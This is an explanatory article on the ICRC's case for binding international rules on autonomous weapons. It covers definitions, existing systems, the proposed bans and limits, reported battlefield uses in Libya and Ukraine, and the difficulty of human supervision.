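# The ICRC's case for binding limits on autonomous weapons

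## What are autonomous weapons, and what does the ICRC want done about them?

An autonomous weapon system, or autonomous weapon, selects and applies force to targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Armed forces already use some, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the neutral humanitarian body that promotes and helps to develop the law of war, argues that such weapons are hard to predict and can act too fast for people to intervene. Since May 2021 it has asked states to adopt binding international rules that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict all others.

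### The ICRC and the law of war

The ICRC, founded in 1863 and based in Geneva, mainly protects and assists the victims of armed conflict. According to its *Our mandate and mission*, it also initiated the original Geneva Convention, which states adopted in 1864. It has pressed governments ever since to adapt the law to new means of fighting. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect wounded troops, prisoners of war and civilians, now bind every state.

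The ICRC cannot make law, but it has an unusual standing with the states that can. States gave it the job of monitoring whether warring parties apply international humanitarian law faithfully, and the statutes of the ICRC (2025) charge it with spreading knowledge of that law and preparing "any development thereof". Dörmann and Maresca, in *The International Committee of the Red Cross and Its Contribution*, attribute its close involvement in treaty negotiations to this status. The ICRC adviser Neil Davison writes in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* that the organization does not recommend new rules lightly.

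The relevant law is international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits whom and what a party to a conflict may attack, and how. The argument over autonomous weapons depends on a few of its rules. The ICRC's late 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, sets them out at length.

*Distinction* requires the parties to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. The law also protects anyone *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight because they are wounded, sick, surrendering or otherwise defenceless. Some objects, such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars, are military objectives by nature. Others can become military objectives through their use. A hotel can be one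 while troops are lodging there, but it stops being one after they leave.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. *Precautions in attack* require commanders to do everything feasible to check that the target is military, to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The ban on *indiscriminate weapons* covers any weapon that its users cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as IHL requires.

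All these duties fall on people. In the ICRC's reading, commanders and combatants must judge whether an attack is lawful, and they remain accountable for that judgement whatever the weapon does by itself.

### How an autonomous weapon works

After a person launches an autonomous weapon or switches it on, its sensors measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals around it. The weapon compares these readings with a target profile, a generalised description such as the outline or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. If something matches, the weapon strikes. Davison says that the vehicle or the victim, not the user, triggers the strike. The user has chosen the type of target but does not know exactly which one the weapon will hit, or when or where.

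A weapon's target profile can also match things that should not be attacked. Peter Maurer, then the ICRC's president, presented its position in a 2021 speech, *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*. He asked diplomats to imagine a weapon whose sensor responds to civilian buses because they are shaped like troop transports. The weapon starts striking buses over a wide area, and the user cannot switch it off.

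The ICRC (2021) proposes distinguishing autonomous weapons from all others by whether a person chooses the specific target. People choose the targets of most armed drones today. Drone operators may be far from the battlefield, but they identify the targets and decide when to fire, as the ICRC explains in *International humanitarian law and the use of drones in armed conflict*. A drone is an autonomous weapon only if it can do both by itself after activation. Autonomy in other functions doesn't count, so a missile that steers itself, or that locks on to a target someone has already picked, is not an autonomous weapon under this definition.

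Armies increasingly use AI decision-support systems, which process large amounts of data to help commanders decide. These are not autonomous weapons, because a person still makes the decision. The ICRC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the military domain* lists them separately and raises other concerns about them, including that people will rely too heavily on their output.

Remote-controlled and autonomous weapons can differ little in practice. Many remote-controlled weapons can already find and track targets by themselves, and the ICRC points out that a software upgrade, or merely a change of doctrine, would let them fire by themselves too. One example it gives is sentry guns at certain borders and military bases, which pick out human targets automatically. As far as the ICRC knew in 2021, a person still had to authorise each use of force, though manufacturers were already offering versions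 that needed no approval.

The definition does not require artificial intelligence. A landmine that explodes under a passing vehicle fits the definition, and the ICRC regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

### The weapons already in use

The ICRC's 2021 paper lists several types in service besides mines. Air defence systems on warships and at military bases shoot down missiles, rockets and mortar rounds; the Phalanx gun on ships is a well-known example. "Active protection" systems defend tanks in a similar way. Some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target, have autonomous modes for attacking radars and possibly vehicles. Certain missiles and sensor-fused munitions seek out warships or tanks.

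Armed forces tightly restrict how they use most of these weapons. They generally aim them at objects that are military by nature, leave the majority in autonomous mode only for short periods, and fix many in place. They mostly use them where there are no civilians, or put up barriers and warning signs to keep civilians out. An operator watches almost all of them in real time and can veto a strike or shut the weapon down. Mines are the main exception, and the harm they did to civilians led states to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997.

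These habits are the model for much of what the ICRC wants written into law, but it fears they will not last. Armies have reasons to let autonomous weapons range more widely and with less supervision, because the weapons offer faster targeting, more armed machines per operator, a way to close off an area without posting soldiers there, and attacks that continue when the enemy jams the radio link.

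The ICRC also said in 2021 that it knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people, other than landmines. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, a commentary by a group that campaigns on weapons issues, challenged that claim almost immediately, citing a UN expert panel's report on fighting in Libya in 2020. According to the panel, drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. The panel added that the autonomous systems could attack without a data link to an operator. The passage suggests that autonomous weapons may have been used against people, but the "or" leaves it unclear which weapon struck, and the passage does not establish that a Kargu-2 chose a human target by itself. In late 2025 the ICRC still said that autonomous weapons were being used against objects rather than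 people.

### From public concern to a call for binding rules

The ICRC took ten years to reach its present position. It first raised the subject publicly in 2011, in a speech by its then president, Jakob Kellenberger, at a conference in San Remo. The speech is printed in Kellenberger and Spoerri (2012), *International Humanitarian Law and New Weapon Technologies*. Kellenberger used the terms differently from today. He called sentry guns and sensor-fused munitions "automated" and reserved "autonomous" for systems that would learn or adapt as circumstances changed, which nobody had yet built into weapons. He doubted whether anyone could program such a system to obey IHL. He also accepted that robots might in some cases cause fewer civilian casualties than conventional weapons, and might behave more cautiously than soldiers.

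By 2014 the ICRC had dropped this distinction. In states' discussions of autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty, it proposed calling a weapon autonomous if it has autonomy in its "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. The new definition didn't depend on how sophisticated the machine was, so it included weapons that navies and armies had already deployed. A total ban based on this definition would require states to give up the guns that protect their ships.

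In April 2015 the ICRC told the CCW meeting that it was "not at this time calling for a ban, nor a moratorium", and that its thinking was still evolving (*Autonomous weapon systems*, 2015). At the UN General Assembly that October, it encouraged states to set limits on autonomy in the critical functions (ICRC, 2015). Over the next five years it worked out what types of limit it wanted, partly in a 2020 report with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). It left open whether states should adopt these limits as binding law, policy standards or shared practice.

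On 12 May 2021, Maurer told diplomats in an online briefing that the ICRC was now convinced that new legally binding rules were needed. These rules would clarify how existing law constrains autonomous weapons and add to that law where it falls short, above all on ethical issues. He thought non-binding measures such as political declarations or good-practice guidance could still help by complementing the binding rules.

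### The three recommendations

The position paper that the ICRC released that day asks states for the following:

1. A ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those designed or used in such a way that their "effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained".
2. A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, meaning those "designed or used to apply force against persons".
3. Regulation of the design and use of all other autonomous weapons, through a combination of:
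   - limits on what the weapons may strike, such as allowing only "objects that are military objectives by nature";
   - restrictions on how long, over how large an area and on what scale armies may use them, partly so that people can exercise judgement and control over a specific attack;
   - limits on the situations of use, such as permitting the weapons only where civilians and civilian objects are absent;
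   - requirements for how people and machines work together, above all so that people can supervise the weapon effectively and can step in and switch it off in time.

The paper argues for banning unpredictable autonomous weapons mainly because their effects are indiscriminate, and for banning anti-personnel autonomous weapons both on ethical grounds and to protect civilians and combatants *hors de combat*.

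The proposal would leave some autonomous weapons legal. A ship's missile-defence gun would stay legal because it fires at missiles, usually far from civilians, while a crew member stands by to switch it off. A loitering munition that hunts military radars could also stay legal if its users confined it to a small enough area, for a short enough time, away from civilians. A sentry gun that opened fire on people without an operator's approval would be illegal anywhere. Active protection on a tank is harder to classify. Its targets are plainly military, but tanks also fight in towns, and a strict limit to places without civilians would force the crew to turn it off there. Maurer stressed that the recommendations leave armies free to use new digital technology in other ways, such as making weapons more precise or improving human decisions.

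The 2021 text left states some room on the third recommendation, since "such as" introduces examples rather than requirements. The ICRC's late-2025 paper is firmer. New rules "must" restrict targets to military objectives by nature and confine use to situations without civilians or civilian objects. The paper also explicitly includes a cap on the number of engagements. It is slightly more flexible on supervision. Users must be able to supervise and intervene "to the maximum extent feasible", and where that is not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself. The two bans are essentially unchanged. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026) presented the CCW's November 2026 review conference as a chance to open negotiations on a new protocol.

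### How experts received the proposal

Specialists who commented in May 2021 expected the ICRC's call for limits to matter. In Defense One's *Red Cross Calls for More Limits on Autonomous Weapons*, Frank Sauer, a researcher at the University of the Federal Armed Forces in Munich, called it "potentially game-changing" because the ICRC's stance had strongly influenced the earlier bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. Article 36 was most pleased with the proposal's structure, which combined bans on some weapons with regulation of the rest. It wrote that talks had struggled for years because participants used unstable terms and talked past one another, and that this structure gave them something common to discuss. It saw a similar structure in an opinion from the French defence ministry's ethics committee and in the proposals of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Article 36 was hardly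 neutral, since its own proposals were structured in much the same way.

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also thought that many states would follow the ICRC's lead. He told Defense One that the position was nuanced and drew on both advocacy groups, some of which wanted a total ban, and the US government, which had pressed for compliance with existing law. He predicted that if the recommendations caught on, the debate would shift to what their terms mean, starting with what makes an autonomous weapon "unpredictable". The ICRC's own explanations support his prediction. Davison counts as unpredictable weapons that learn new targets during use and "perhaps" all weapons controlled by machine learning. Including all of the latter would make the ban far wider.

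## Why ban weapons that are unpredictable or that target people?

The scope of the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons depends on what makes a weapon unpredictable. The ICRC gives several causes, some of which a careful user can reduce, but others they can do very little about.

### Where the unpredictability comes from

The ICRC wrote in 2021 that every autonomous weapon is unpredictable to a degree because the user does not choose the specific target. This is true even of a ship's missile-defence gun, though it matters less there because few other things move like an incoming missile.

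A weapon's surroundings also make it less predictable. The longer it stays active and the larger the area it covers, the more likely it is that something unexpected will match its target profile. Darkness and bad weather can affect its sensors. Enemies may hack it or feed it false signals (spoofing), and it may interact with other weapons in ways nobody foresaw. The ICRC concludes that these weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, so good results on a test range may be a poor guide to how they perform in combat.

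Machine learning makes a weapon hard to predict wherever the user sends it. Engineers train the software on examples instead of writing rules for recognising a target, and they often cannot say afterwards what exactly it responds to. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on IHL, reprints a 2021 article from The Verge in which the drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn calls current AI systems "highly brittle". He cited a study in which changing a single pixel led the software to a radically different conclusion about an image, and worried that a weapon might classify a child as a soldier. Some software could also keep learning after launch, and its targeting could then drift from what engineers and lawyers had approved.

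Swarms, groups of weapons that coordinate with one another, can behave in ways that nobody programmed into any single unit, because interaction between the units produces new patterns, known as emergent behaviour. According to the ICRC, a commander could at best estimate how likely a swarm is to behave in a given way, based on the conditions that people had anticipated.

### Firing blind

The ICRC's legal argument for the ban has four steps:

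1. IHL already prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, such as those that users cannot direct at a specific military objective.
2. The user of an autonomous weapon does not pick the target, so directing the weapon means foreseeing what will trigger it.
3. Users who cannot understand, predict and explain what the weapon will do cannot foresee this. Using it is "tantamount to blind firing".
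4. Such weapons are therefore already unlawful, and states should ban them expressly, so that everyone knows which autonomous weapons count as indiscriminate.

A soldier aims a rifle by pointing it at someone, but the user of an autonomous weapon can only choose a target profile, a place and a time. The ICRC therefore treats each strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, which is the last time anyone has to act. At that moment the commander must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins.

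The third step is more open to dispute, because a system's behaviour can be predictable even if nobody can explain it. A manufacturer could test a vision system on a vast number of images and learn how often it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, without being able to say why. The ICRC wants the explanation as well, partly because it is hard to hold anyone responsible when nobody can explain why a weapon struck a particular person. The ICRC could also reply that an error rate holds only under conditions like those of the test, and that an enemy will try to create different ones. That is a good reason to distrust test results, but it supports strict limits on where armies use opaque software at least as well as it supports a ban.

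A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if it is indiscriminate in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use. Other weapons can still be used indiscriminately in a particular attack. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that targets a certain type of troop carrier. Launching it where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it would be an indiscriminate attack, though using it in an empty desert might be lawful. Switching it on without knowing what else might trigger it would also be indiscriminate, even if it happened to hit a troop carrier. The ICRC compares this with a satellite-guided bomb, whose user has to understand the guidance system to know whether enemy interference could send the bomb astray. The proposed ban covers both indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate use, since it applies to weapons "designed or used" in an unpredictable way.

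### How predictable is predictable enough?

All weapons are somewhat unpredictable. Artillery shells scatter and missiles malfunction, yet nobody thinks this makes them all illegal. The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons therefore covers those whose effects cannot be "sufficiently" predicted, and its late-2025 paper comes closest to defining that word. Users must be able to predict the weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty", enough to tell whether they can direct it at a specific military objective and to limit what it does. This includes knowing how its sensors work, what its target profile contains and how it might fail.

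The ICRC sets no maximum error rate and no standard for testing. Vague standards are normal in IHL, which also leaves commanders to judge what civilian harm is "excessive", but here the vagueness could decide how much the ban covers. A government that trusts its own tests could call almost any weapon predictable. But the ICRC lists weapons that incorporate machine learning, along with certain swarms, as likely to be unpredictable, which suggests a broader ban. In a 2024 speech published by the ICRC, its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, said more bluntly that opaque machine-learning software must not control the use of force in war. On that reading, the ban would cover most weapons that recognise their targets with modern AI, including ones whose software stays fixed after training.

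The ICRC's reasoning about swarms shows how hard it is to define which weapons are too unpredictable. It objects that a commander using a swarm would have only probabilities to go on. The same is true of a gunner firing shells, but the gunner chooses the point of aim, and armies have measured how shells scatter around it. Nobody has comparable measurements for a swarm that meets an enemy it was not tested against. A workable threshold would probably have to depend on whether the known error rates still hold where the army intends to use the weapon. The ICRC said in 2021 that it wanted to work out with states exactly what the bans would cover.

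### Would machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers?

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, set out the best-known argument for autonomous weapons in a 2013 report that Rešlová excerpts. Its proponents say that a machine should be judged against the people who would otherwise decide, "which is not always a very high standard", so it need not be perfect. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed building an "ethical governor" into military robots to make them obey IHL. Heyns added that if robots could comply better than humans, there might even be an obligation to use them.

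The ICRC replies that it is a mistake to compare how well machines and people comply with IHL, because only people have duties under it. The proper comparison is between people who use weapons against targets they specifically choose and people who use weapons without choosing specific targets. The ICRC says autonomous weapons add to whatever trouble commanders have in foreseeing the effects of an attack. It also rejects the claim that these weapons are more precise, because their users know less about what they will hit.

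The ICRC is right about who has the duties, but its reply does not settle which arrangement kills fewer civilians. Heyns's proponents could accept the comparison and still say that a frightened soldier who picks the target personally may make more mistakes than a well-tested sensor. Testing that claim would require error rates, which the ICRC does not offer. Maurer stressed a stronger point in 2021, that armies could still use the same technology in other ways. If software is better than a soldier at telling a tank from a tractor, it can advise the soldier, who still makes the choice. The case for full autonomy then rests largely on situations where this is impractical, such as when the enemy has jammed the radio link.

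Recent fighting has produced little evidence about how reliable autonomous targeting is. In 2021, Kallenborn called the error rate of targeting software in real use an open question. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), a report on a Ukrainian test of autonomous drones, says it is unclear how well the drones chose and attacked targets compared with human pilots.

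### Why people are harder to target lawfully than tanks

The argument against anti-personnel autonomous weapons would hold even if their sensors were very good, because a person's legal status depends on what they are doing and why, and can change within seconds. A tank, by contrast, is a military objective by nature and usually remains one.

The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A civilian who does this to help the enemy is taking a direct part in hostilities and may be attacked during the theft, but one who steals for personal gain may not be attacked, even though both thefts would look the same on camera. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian when there is doubt.

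Surrender is no easier to recognise. No single gesture has an agreed meaning. Belgium and France, among others, treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada regard it as a request to negotiate. A soldier putting down a rifle and raising both hands may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder the rifle and fire. Wounded soldiers may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in pain or move towards the enemy to get medical help. The ICRC does not believe that a target profile can account for all of this. A commander also cannot solve the problem by checking at launch that only enemy fighters are in the area, because some of them may be wounded or surrender before the weapon strikes.

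People also get these judgements wrong, and the ICRC admits that they are already difficult. A critic could add that armies lawfully fire artillery shells at soldiers, though a shell cannot recognise surrender either. But the gunner chooses where and when to attack, based on what is known at the time. With an autonomous weapon, nobody makes that judgement about the person who eventually triggers it.

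The ICRC also warns of *denial of quarter*, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, and which IHL forbids. The ICRC says weapons that cannot recognise a clear surrender or a defenceless person, and so attack anyway, may violate this rule, depending on how an army uses them. The danger is greatest with swarms or other large-scale use, where many weapons could strike people who are already out of the fight.

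In both papers, the ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage" realistic combat situations in which using an autonomous weapon against people would not carry a significant risk of violating the law. It does not say that every such use would be unlawful, so its claim is weaker than the one about unpredictable weapons, which it considers illegal already. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would therefore probably outlaw some uses that current law allows, at least in theory. The ICRC also relies on ethics to justify going further than current law.

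### Death by algorithm

The ICRC's ethical argument is that only people can deliberate about whether to kill and answer for the decision, however sophisticated weapons and software become. Without effective human deliberation, it argues, nobody has made a morally responsible decision or recognised the dignity of the person killed. Nor can anyone show restraint, as a soldier can by deciding not to shoot even when the law permits it. A weapon that strikes whatever matches its target profile reduces a human life to sensor data, which the ICRC calls "death by algorithm".

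This is somewhat at odds with the ICRC's legal reasoning. In its late-2025 paper, the ICRC insists that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, which would mean that human agency has not vanished. The two claims are compatible if the ethical objection is that, although someone decided to attack, no one considered whether to kill this particular person. The objection then depends on whether that matters morally, and it would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. Those who judge weapons only by how many people they kill unlawfully will think it doesn't matter, and some of the proponents Heyns described argued that rejecting the technology altogether could itself be a failure to protect life.

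The ethical argument also applies to more weapons than the proposed ban covers. An autonomous weapon that destroys a tank will usually kill the crew, and nobody will have deliberated about them either. The ICRC accepts that its concerns extend to every autonomous weapon that endangers people, but says they are most acute when people are the targets. It notes that most people agree an algorithm should not determine who lives or dies, but often leave unclear which weapons this rules out. Drawing the line at weapons aimed directly at people is a compromise that exempts weapons armies already have.

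### The precedent of landmines

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty outlaws mines that explode because of the presence, proximity or contact of a person, but leaves anti-vehicle mines legal. The ICRC regards the treaty as a direct precedent for banning autonomous weapons that target people, since it distinguishes between people and objects as triggers.

The comparison with anti-personnel mines is imperfect. Mines cannot distinguish a soldier from a child and can stay dangerous long after the fighting has moved on, while a drone with a camera might make some distinctions and its battery soon runs out. States also had long experience of mines before they banned them. The ICRC wants states to act on autonomous weapons before armies develop anti-personnel versions, because it thinks a ban would be most effective then. Recent reports suggest that little time may be left for that.

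### Have autonomous weapons already attacked people?

The UN panel's 2021 report on Libya did not say for certain that autonomous systems had killed anyone, as the Lieber Institute's legal analysis *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) noted. In the article that Rešlová reprints, Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning in the attack. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, but pointed out that nobody knew whether it had been, and that howitzers and long-range missiles were also in use in that battle. The drone's Turkish maker, STM, had advertised algorithms for attacking targets such as a "vehicle, person etc." After the UN report came out, the company denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous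 strike capability*. Outsiders can't easily check because, as Kallenborn said, a Kargu-2 looks the same whether or not someone is controlling it.

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (June 2026) reports a more direct claim from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. He described a single test in which ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut, then switched to a "Terminator mode" that would find and attack any target in a set area. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to around mid-2024.

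The evidence for the deaths is limited. According to InternetUA, piloted drones inspected the area afterwards and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, which led to the conclusion that the autonomous drones had killed them. Soldiers at a front line could have died from other causes, and a manufacturer has reasons to advertise what its products can do. A Ukrainian commander said that his pilots used only semi-autonomous systems, with people making the key decisions. But if Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, the test comes very close to what the ICRC fears. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes the drones as set to destroy everything they encountered. Such drones would also attack the wounded and anyone trying to surrender.

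The best-documented deaths are of civilians whom the weapon was apparently not targeting. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in southern Ukraine. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that relied on Ukrainian experts, officials and forensic investigators. They found that the drones used in such attacks had cameras and Nvidia minicomputers costing a few hundred dollars each, but no antennas for contact with an operator. The minicomputer in the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, so the experts could examine its code, which they said showed what kinds of target it had been trained to attack. They believe that an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where it selects an object such as a propane tank by itself. This drone crashed into a wall on the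 way, and the debris killed the three people, according to NTB's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026).

*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. The technical findings come from one side in the war. The newspaper's reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but the article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. If the findings are correct, the drone was an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, but probably not an anti-personnel one, since it was seeking an object. A ban on targeting people would not have covered it, but the ICRC's proposed limits on other autonomous weapons would have, because a petrol station is not a military objective by nature and there were civilians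 around it.

Both armies are still experimenting. Meduza reports that, according to Ukraine, Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, while Ukraine is testing AI in Crimea that selects targets independently. The day after the New York Times story, the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president warned in a joint statement that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning letting machines target people autonomously. Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) adds that neither organization had confirmed the use of autonomous weapons on the battlefield. This can hardly refer to missile-defence guns, which the ICRC has long counted as autonomous. If Kokhanovskyy is right, someone had crossed that line two years earlier, and the ICRC's statement in late 2025 that such weapons were used only against objects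 was already out of date. That one test weakens the ICRC's argument that a ban would only hold armies to what they already do, though it does not amount to a general practice.

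## How can people control a weapon that acts faster than they can?

The two proposed bans would leave some of the fastest autonomous weapons legal, including the guns that defend ships against missiles. The ICRC would regulate these weapons through its third recommendation, which combines human supervision with limits on targets, time, area and situation.

In its 2021 paper, the ICRC accepted that speed gives armies an advantage, because an autonomous weapon can detect, track and strike a target sooner than a person could. But it warned that people may lose control over the use of force and that conflicts may escalate. For example, two opposing systems could return each other's fire before either commander knew what had started the exchange. A weapon can also act so fast that nobody has time to stop it from hitting civilians.

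### When the law may require a slower weapon

In the ICRC's legal argument, speed matters mainly because attackers have a duty to take precautions. The ICRC does not propose banning fast weapons as such. Its late-2025 paper says that if a weapon selects and strikes targets too quickly for its user to prevent civilian harm, the law may require the attacker to use another weapon that leaves time to intervene, if that is feasible. The same applies if an autonomous weapon makes it impossible to warn civilians and another weapon would not. Technical safeguards, such as a mechanism that switches the weapon off by itself, do not satisfy the duty on their own.

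The duty to take precautions extends only to what is "feasible", meaning practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. Suppose a missile is flying towards a ship at 680 metres per second, about twice the speed of sound. If the ship detects it 20 kilometres away, the crew has about 29 seconds. When the missile is 1.5 kilometres away, about 2 seconds remain. The crew has time to supervise the defence as a whole and perhaps to stop it if the radar contact turns out to be an airliner, but hardly enough to approve each shot. No slower weapon would save the ship, so the duty does not rule out the fast one. An attacker who sends loitering munitions to hunt for vehicles behind enemy lines has a weaker excuse, having usually chosen the moment, and may be able to use a drone with an operator instead.

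The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) went further, suggesting that weapons be designed so that an operator always gets an alert and enough time to intervene or approve before an attack begins. Emily Defina, an ICRC legal adviser, also wrote in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that autonomous systems may need to work "at human speed". Applied strictly, either idea would prevent the crew from using the ship's gun just when they needed it most. The late-2025 paper avoids this problem by requiring timely intervention only where feasible. But its fallback, a self-destruct mechanism, only limits how long a weapon stays dangerous. The weapon could still strike the wrong target before it self-destructs, so people must exercise most of their control before launch.

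### Judging every strike in advance

As the ICRC reads the law, the user must be satisfied when activating the weapon that every possible strike would be lawful, allowing for all relevant changes that are reasonably foreseeable. The longer the weapon operates and the larger the area it covers, the more the user has to foresee, and at some point nobody can foresee enough. The ICRC concludes that users can make this assessment only under strict limits.

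Its example of a civilian vehicle shows why time matters. Troops requisition the vehicle to get to the front, which can make it a military objective, but only while they are using it. Suppose a commander sees soldiers getting in at noon and launches a weapon that recognises that type of vehicle. By two o'clock the soldiers may have got out and the owner may be driving home. The vehicle still looks the same to the weapon's sensors, but the commander's judgement that it is a military objective is no longer correct. If the weapon had been active for only ten minutes, that judgement would probably have stayed correct. Limiting the weapon to a small area would also have helped, because the commander could have checked it for other vehicles of that type.

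This is also why the ICRC wants to restrict targets to military objectives by nature. Their status is more stable, and they are easier to tell apart from civilian objects. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon set to detect the sonar signature, shape and course of a particular type of military submarine. But if soldiers have taken over ordinary utility trucks, a weapon set to target those trucks may well strike similar ones carrying fleeing civilians.

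Some simple arithmetic, again only an illustration, shows how much the surroundings matter. Suppose a weapon detects and strikes 95% of the enemy trucks it encounters, and 2% of civilian trucks trigger it by mistake. If there are 5 enemy trucks and 200 civilian ones in the area, the expected numbers of strikes are:

- enemy trucks: 0.95 × 5 = 4.75
- civilian trucks: 0.02 × 200 = 4

Almost half of the strikes would hit civilians, even though the manufacturer could truthfully advertise a false-trigger rate of 2%. If the area had 10 civilian trucks instead of 200, the expected number of strikes on them would fall to 0.2, or about one in 25 of all strikes.

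The expected number of mistaken strikes is the false-trigger rate multiplied by the number of civilian objects the weapon encounters. Restricting targets to things like tanks and radars reduces the rate, because few civilian objects resemble them. Limits on time and area reduce the number of encounters. If 20 civilian trucks an hour use a road, a weapon encounters 200 of them in ten hours but only 10 in half an hour, so a commander who knows when the enemy convoy is due can avoid most of the danger. Using the weapon only where there are no civilians brings the number of encounters close to zero. A cap on the number of strikes is less effective. If the weapon had to stop after three, it would hit about 1.4 civilian trucks on average instead of 4, but the proportion of strikes that were mistaken would be the same.

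Even with only 10 civilian trucks, the weapon would have about an 18% chance of hitting at least one, if its errors were independent. The law does not require attackers to be certain, and the ICRC itself asks only for a reasonable degree of certainty. But the ICRC does not have to decide whether 18% is acceptable, because its proposed rules would forbid using this weapon anywhere near civilian trucks.

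The user must also judge proportionality without knowing which target the weapon will strike or who will be nearby. The ICRC accepts that several strikes can be judged together if they belong to a single attack with defined limits. For example, if an army sends loitering munitions against several radars to break through an enemy's air defences, each strike contributes to the value of the whole attack. But an army that leaves a weapon to strike whatever it finds over several days would have to justify each strike separately and in advance.

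### The SIPRI and ICRC study of human control

Many of these limits come from the ICRC's work with SIPRI. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, drew on further research and a two-day workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, which brought together about thirty speakers and participants. The workshop went through fictional but realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, varying such things as the presence of civilians, the target profile, the sensors and how long the weapon could loiter. No single set of controls suited every scenario. The report concluded that most uses would need a combination of three types:

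- *Controls on the weapon's parameters* restrict its targets, its effects, and the time and area in which it operates. They also include fail-safe mechanisms, such as one that deactivates a weapon when it leaves its assigned area.
- *Controls on the environment* keep the weapon away from civilians, or civilians away from the weapon, for example with exclusion zones, barriers and warnings.
- *Controls through human-machine interaction* let people supervise the weapon, veto a strike or switch the weapon off.

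If one type of control is weak, the others have to be stricter. A ship defending itself against many missiles at once cannot rely much on its operators' reactions, so it needs tighter limits on what the weapon may shoot at and on who else may be in the area.

The experts at the workshop disagreed about why such controls are necessary. Some thought engineers might one day build weapons that overcome the legal difficulties, and that users would then need less control. Others believed that IHL requires people to make certain judgements however good the technology becomes. Both groups accepted the three types of control as a minimum, which suggests states could agree on limits without first settling what machines will be able to do. But the agreement may not last, because the first group would presumably want to relax the limits as the technology improves.

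### How well do people supervise machines?

People are generally bad at supervising automated systems. Their attention wanders, and automation makes them less aware of what is going on. According to the ICRC's 2019 report, a supervisor needs continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene and some means of doing so, such as a communication link, though even these are often not enough.

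Boulanin and colleagues describe three main problems. People trust a system too much and watch it less carefully the more reliable it seems. They can also trust it too little and disregard correct information. The researchers' example is the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Finally, an operator who has had nothing to do for hours may be unable to grasp the situation quickly enough when something goes wrong. The researchers blame this problem for two incidents in Iraq in 2003, in which American Patriot air defences fired on friendly forces. The commander in charge of the Patriots described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

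The 29 seconds in the missile example is therefore an optimistic figure, since it applies only if the operator is alert when the missile appears. Requiring approval for each strike might not solve the problem either. If operators accept whatever target the machine proposes, the weapon may be an autonomous one "masquerading" as remote-controlled, according to the report. Better training, better displays and a more active role for operators can help, but the evidence supports the ICRC's decision not to rely on supervision alone.

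The report's recommendations were fairly general. It recommended that states work out how the three types of control apply in practice and base any international limits on those controls. It also recommended that states clarify which controls IHL already requires and where states need new rules. Those rules should build on existing law and military practice without specifying human control in technical detail. The report also recommended that armies consider control from the earliest study of a weapon through to its purchase.

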